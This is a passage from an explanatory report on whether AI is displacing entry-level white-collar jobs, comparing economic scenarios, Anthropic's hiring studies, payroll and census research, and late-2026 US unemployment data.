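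In the extreme scenario, the share of tasks that people do with AI would have to grow about 21-fold in three and a half years, from the roughly 1.4% implied by the starting values that Korinek and colleagues chose for mid-2026. Anthropic wrote on its public page for the scenarios, *What will our economic future look like?*, that this would probably take self-improving AI systems and rapid adoption. Some of the outside economists who reviewed the model considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what is already visible.

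Unemployment in the model also depends heavily on how fast pay adjusts. When Korinek and colleagues reran the extreme scenario with cognitive workers' pay adjusting very slowly, overall unemployment reached 15.2%. When pay adjusted immediately, unemployment was only 3.1%, but those workers earned 42% less than they would have without AI. Amodei could therefore be right about how much work AI will take over but wrong about the unemployment rate, because wages could fall instead.

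None of these runs reaches 20%, but the model omits robots and the drop in demand for other businesses when people lose their wages, both of which could push unemployment higher. It also omits government responses and people who give up looking for work, both of which could lower the rate.

The model also does not distinguish junior staff from senior staff, so it cannot be used to test whether half of entry-level jobs will disappear. The 22 million jobs lost in the extreme scenario are enough to include such a loss, which would be 12.8 million jobs using ITIF's upper figure.

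Korinek and colleagues did not assign probabilities to the scenarios. "These scenarios are not predetermined," McCrory said in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Some coverage was less careful, such as Jassem (2026), whose headline, *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, matches only the extreme scenario. When Korinek and colleagues ran the expectations of surveyed US adults through the model, the median unemployment rate was 4.6%, the same as in the substantial scenario.

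Almost all of the difference between the three scenarios appears after 2027. The quiet labour market McCrory described in July fits all three, and he and his co-authors wrote that none can yet be ruled out.

### Hiring at Anthropic and its customers

Anthropic's research on individual employers gives more support to Amodei's account of how displacement begins. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, reported that junior positions made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring than before. By August 2026, interactive AI agents there were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relays a Guardian article, reports that entry-level hires have fallen from nearly 30% of technical hires to 9% since March 2025. The number of beginners hired may have fallen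 less than their share if Anthropic was hiring more people overall. To hire as many beginners as before, it would need to hire more than three times as many technical staff.

For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), published in November, Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described reduced hiring but few layoffs. Neely's *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (2026) reports that two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, while only two companies described someone losing a job because their position was eliminated. One company cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after it brought in an AI agent to check documents. Another decided it could do without junior analysts because executives could now query its databases themselves.

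Claude users also expect junior workers to be the most at risk of losing their jobs. In an Anthropic survey of about 9,700 users, 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, while more than a third saw a greater than 60% chance that a junior colleague would lose theirs. About 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematical jobs, which make up 4% of US employment, so the results may not reflect what other office workers expect.

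Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings, since evidence that employers need fewer recruits could help sell its product. Researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the report on Anthropic's own staff, which came out when the newspaper expected the company could list its shares as soon as November. The interviewed companies were also paying customers, so they probably use AI more than most employers. Still, their hiring cuts and few layoffs match what Amodei said would come first. If many other employers are doing the same, national payroll records should show junior employment falling behind even while layoffs remain low.

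## What payroll and official statistics show

Payroll records show young workers falling behind in the occupations most exposed to AI, mainly because employers are hiring fewer of them. The records show no loss of jobs across the economy as a whole. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports both findings in an August revision that extends its data to June 2026. By then, employment of 22–25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed ones, up from a 15% gap in July 2025.

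### The 19% gap

ADP runs the payroll for firms that employ more than 26 million US workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford followed a fixed set of these firms from January 2021, with a sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They ranked occupations by the exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, divided them into five groups, and compared employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

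Across all ages, the differences are small. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% up to June 2026, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. Among 22–25-year-olds, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Dividing one by the other gives the headline figure:

$$\frac{1 - 0.11}{1 + 0.10} = \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.81$$

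Employment among young workers in AI-exposed occupations has fallen 11%. It is 19% below the level it would have reached by keeping pace with their peers' employment, but almost half of that gap comes from growth in other occupations rather than from the fall itself.

Employment grew by about 10% among workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations, so a general slump in those occupations can't explain the fall among younger workers.

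An 11% fall is far short of half. The gap is also not widening any faster than before. It took 32 months to reach 15%, or about 5.6 percentage points a year, and then grew by 4 points in 11 months, or about 4.4 a year. If it kept growing at between those rates, it would reach roughly 36% to 41% by May 2030. Brynjolfsson and colleagues make no such projection, and 22–25-year-olds in exposed occupations are only a stand-in for entry-level white-collar workers. The group includes customer service staff, for example, and leaves out a 27-year-old first-year lawyer.

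### Why 13%, 16% and 19% are not one series

The 2025 versions of the study led with a 13% decline and then a 16% one. Those estimates come from a regression that controls for shocks to individual firms by comparing more and less exposed workers at the same firm in the same month. The new 19% does not include this control, so the difference between 13% and 19% doesn't show that the gap grew by nearly half in a year. If a bank cuts all its hiring equally, the cut doesn't affect the earlier estimates, but it can add to the 19% if the bank employs mostly exposed workers.

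The evidence from within firms has become weaker. The August 2025 version of the paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated a decline of 11.7 log points (roughly 11%) for the most exposed fifth of occupations. With the same rules for choosing firms, the current data give a decline of 5.3 log points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The estimated decline for the next most exposed fifth rose from 10.5 to 12.8 log points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have also improved how they match job titles to occupations, and these estimates are sensitive to that change.

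### Fewer hires, more automation, steady pay

Since 2022, both hiring and departures have slowed for workers of all ages. Among young workers, departures slowed at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, whereas a wave of layoffs would have had the opposite effect. The employment gap between these occupations came from hiring, which slowed more in the most exposed ones. Amodei described the same order of events to Axios, with hiring slowing before layoffs, and Anthropic's customers reported it in interviews.

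Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used the Anthropic Economic Index to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks to Claude (automation) from those where they mostly work alongside it (augmentation). Among 22–25-year-olds, employment grew about 10 percentage points less for each standard deviation increase in automation, which is a typical difference between occupations. Augmentation had no clear effect on this age group, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster where augmentation was common. The pattern is much the same with newer releases of the Index, which include business use.

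One possible reason is that AI is good at codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, and worse at what they learn through practice. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely on it, but that relationship is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for how many graduates work in each occupation.

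Base pay has barely diverged between jobs that are more and less exposed to AI. So far employers are adjusting headcount rather than salaries. This matters for Amodei's unemployment forecast because the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario produces far more unemployment when pay is slow to adjust. However, the ADP salary figures exclude bonuses and shares, which may be where pay is adjusting in well-paid office jobs.

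### Rival explanations

Interest rates began rising in March 2022, technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic, and remote work makes beginners harder to train. Any of these could have hurt young office workers around the time ChatGPT appeared. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the result, and leaving out technology firms shrinks it only slightly. To test other explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared job growth among 22–25-year-olds in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, adjusting for each explanation in turn and using only firms with records going back to 2018.

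| Adjustment | Growth in most exposed fifth minus growth in least exposed fifth |
|---|---|
| None | −18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Remote work | −15 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9 |
| All three | −8, not statistically significant |

Adjusting for the share of graduates in an occupation cuts the estimated effect of AI by at least half. Whether that adjustment is right depends on why graduates are struggling. If AI is best at the things colleges teach, the share of graduates partly measures exposure to AI, and adjusting for it removes some of the effect the economists are looking for. If disrupted schooling during the pandemic left graduates less prepared, the adjustment is right. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without it as the ends of a range.

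Some of the weakness in AI-exposed jobs also began too early for ChatGPT to have caused it, as *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Sabet and colleagues, 2026) argues. In the ADP records, exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to the others in the first months of the pandemic, then lost all of that gain by November 2022. If this had been only the end of a boom, the fall should have stopped there, but the exposed group then lost about 17 more points. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the main results monthly on a public dashboard, notes that with the fullest set of controls the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024. It attributes the earlier declines mostly to causes other than AI.

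National surveys show a smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, employment among the most exposed fifth of young workers fell 13 points behind that of the least exposed fifth in the ADP sample, but only 2 points behind in the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau. ADP's clients include few very small firms, so some of the young workers missing from its data may have found jobs at employers outside the sample. The bureau also changed how it weights the survey in 2024, which makes totals hard to compare across years.

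The breakdown by industry is more useful than the total for judging Amodei's forecast. In professional services, information and finance, the two sources nearly agree. The gap is 23 points in the payroll data and 21 in the survey, although the survey's margin of error puts it anywhere from 7 to 35. Most of the disagreement comes from education, health care and public administration. The payroll result therefore has the best outside support in the industries Amodei named.

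This evidence does not prove that AI caused the gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive. The link to automation is their best evidence that AI contributed, because higher interest rates or remote work would not obviously affect occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude more than others.

### Census, Yale and Danish studies

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found a similar result in official US records that link workers to their employers. It sorts workers by industry and state instead of occupation, so a programmer and a receptionist at the same software company count as equally exposed to AI. In the most exposed fifth of these groups, employment of 22–24-year-olds fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Tucker estimates that interest rate policy may account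 for up to a quarter of the relative decline.

Two details in Tucker's results fit poorly with the AI explanation. Hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT appeared, when few companies could have worked out how to replace a junior employee with it. By early 2025 the hiring rate had largely recovered, though from a smaller base of employees. If that recovery lasted, junior employment in the exposed industries has settled at a lower level rather than continuing to fall toward zero. However, the ADP gap kept widening after early 2025.

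The Budget Lab at Yale studies workers of all ages. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* explains that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, fewer people should be working in the occupations most at risk. Instead, the researchers found broad stability over the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. In its 2026 work, the Budget Lab still finds little relationship between AI exposure and changes in total employment, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026).

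These results are more compatible than they seem. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the Stanford sample in November 2022, and a little over half of them worked in the two most exposed groups. Those young workers were about 4% of all employees, so a 19% gap among them amounts to less than 1% of total employment, which would barely show up in Yale's tracker. The tracker's source, the Current Population Survey, also could not easily pick out these workers. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* points out that the survey is much smaller than the ADP sample, which limits comparisons of narrow age groups.

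Danish evidence is harder to reconcile with an effect of AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked workers whether they use AI chatbots and linked the answers to government records of their jobs and pay. They compared changes between users and non-users, and between workplaces that had and had not adopted chatbots. They ruled out effects larger than 2% on earnings or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's release. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reported that this also held for early-career jobs.

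The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that Denmark has the same pattern by age as the United States, but the pattern is no stronger at firms that encourage staff to use AI. If AI were the cause, those firms should have cut junior jobs most. A study of US firms by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger did find that junior employment fell sharply at companies that adopted AI compared with those that didn't.

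Part of the disagreement is about timing. The Danish results run only to late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release and before AI agents were widely used at work. Comparing firms that have adopted AI with firms that haven't may also understate its effect on hiring. A company that stops hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work soon may not have adopted much AI yet, so it would count as a non-adopter.

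### Unemployment in November 2026

The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Among people aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree, it was 2.4%, down from 2.9%. Unemployment has fallen further below Amodei's range since he made the forecast, including among the workers he was most worried about.

Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, pointed out that the rate fell because people left the labour force, which economists call the wrong reason. Over the year, the number of unemployed people fell by 913,000, but the number in work also fell, by 123,000. If the same share of adults were working or looking for work as in November 2025, but no more of them had jobs than do now, unemployment would be about 5%.

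AI is probably not the main reason people left the labour force. The share of adults in the labour force has hardly changed since January, so most of the drop happened within about two months. People giving up because of AI should be leaving gradually. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, an economist Rainey quotes, sees no weakness. He thinks employers have stopped adding jobs because nearly everyone who wants a job already has one.

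Recent graduates are doing worse. Their unemployment rate rose from 5.3% to about 5.7% at the end of 2025. Quartz (2026), citing New York Fed figures, reported that the rate was 5.7% in the first quarter of 2026, when 41.5% of recent graduates were in jobs that don't require a degree.

Economists disagree about how much of this to blame on AI. According to CBS News, Natalia Emanuel, an economist at the New York Fed, attributes "the bulk of the rise in youth unemployment" to remote work, which makes it harder for managers to train beginners. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* blames low hiring in every industry, including those that employ few young graduates. But Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that the chances of finding a job or switching to a new one have fallen more for workers with high exposure to AI than for others.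 A general hiring slowdown would not by itself explain that difference.

### How office jobs can shrink while unemployment stays low

White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. These figures come from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. The report's main estimate, as reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), is that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. The researchers wrote that the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but were never hired.

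The size of the shortfall depends on the baseline. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* puts growth in the core white-collar industries at 49,000 jobs a month in the decade before April 2023. If that pace had continued, those industries would now have about 2.7 million more jobs than they do, rather than 1.5 million more. But that decade includes the hiring spree after the pandemic, which was unlikely to last. The Burning Glass and RAISE US researchers say the end of that spree and higher interest rates may explain part of the gap.

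Even if 1.5 million jobs were missing and each meant one more unemployed person, the unemployment rate would be only 4.9% instead of 4.0%. In practice, many of those people will have taken other work or stayed in education. A Federal Reserve summary, *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, attributes most of the decline in employment among young workers in AI-exposed occupations to fewer people moving straight into a job from outside the labour force, where they don't count as unemployed.

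The core white-collar industries account for only about 22% of US employment, or 34 million jobs, so job growth in hospitals, restaurants and schools can outweigh their losses. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that these industries' output kept growing for three years while their employment fell, so the job losses were not due to a lack of business. Customers bought more, as the Jevons argument predicts, but not enough to prevent the losses.

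The national unemployment rate can be low even when many displaced workers have not recovered, as happened after US manufacturing lost jobs in the early 2000s. Factories employed 3 million fewer people in 2006 than in 2000, a fall of 18%, yet unemployment averaged 4.6% that year. Axios notes that many of the displaced workers retired early, stayed out of work or ended up in lower-paid jobs.

Most of those factory jobs disappeared in and around the 2001 recession and never came back. White-collar employment is now falling while the economy grows, so a recession could turn slow hiring into layoffs just as other industries stopped hiring. Unemployment could then rise quickly, and economists would struggle to tell how much of the rise AI had caused.
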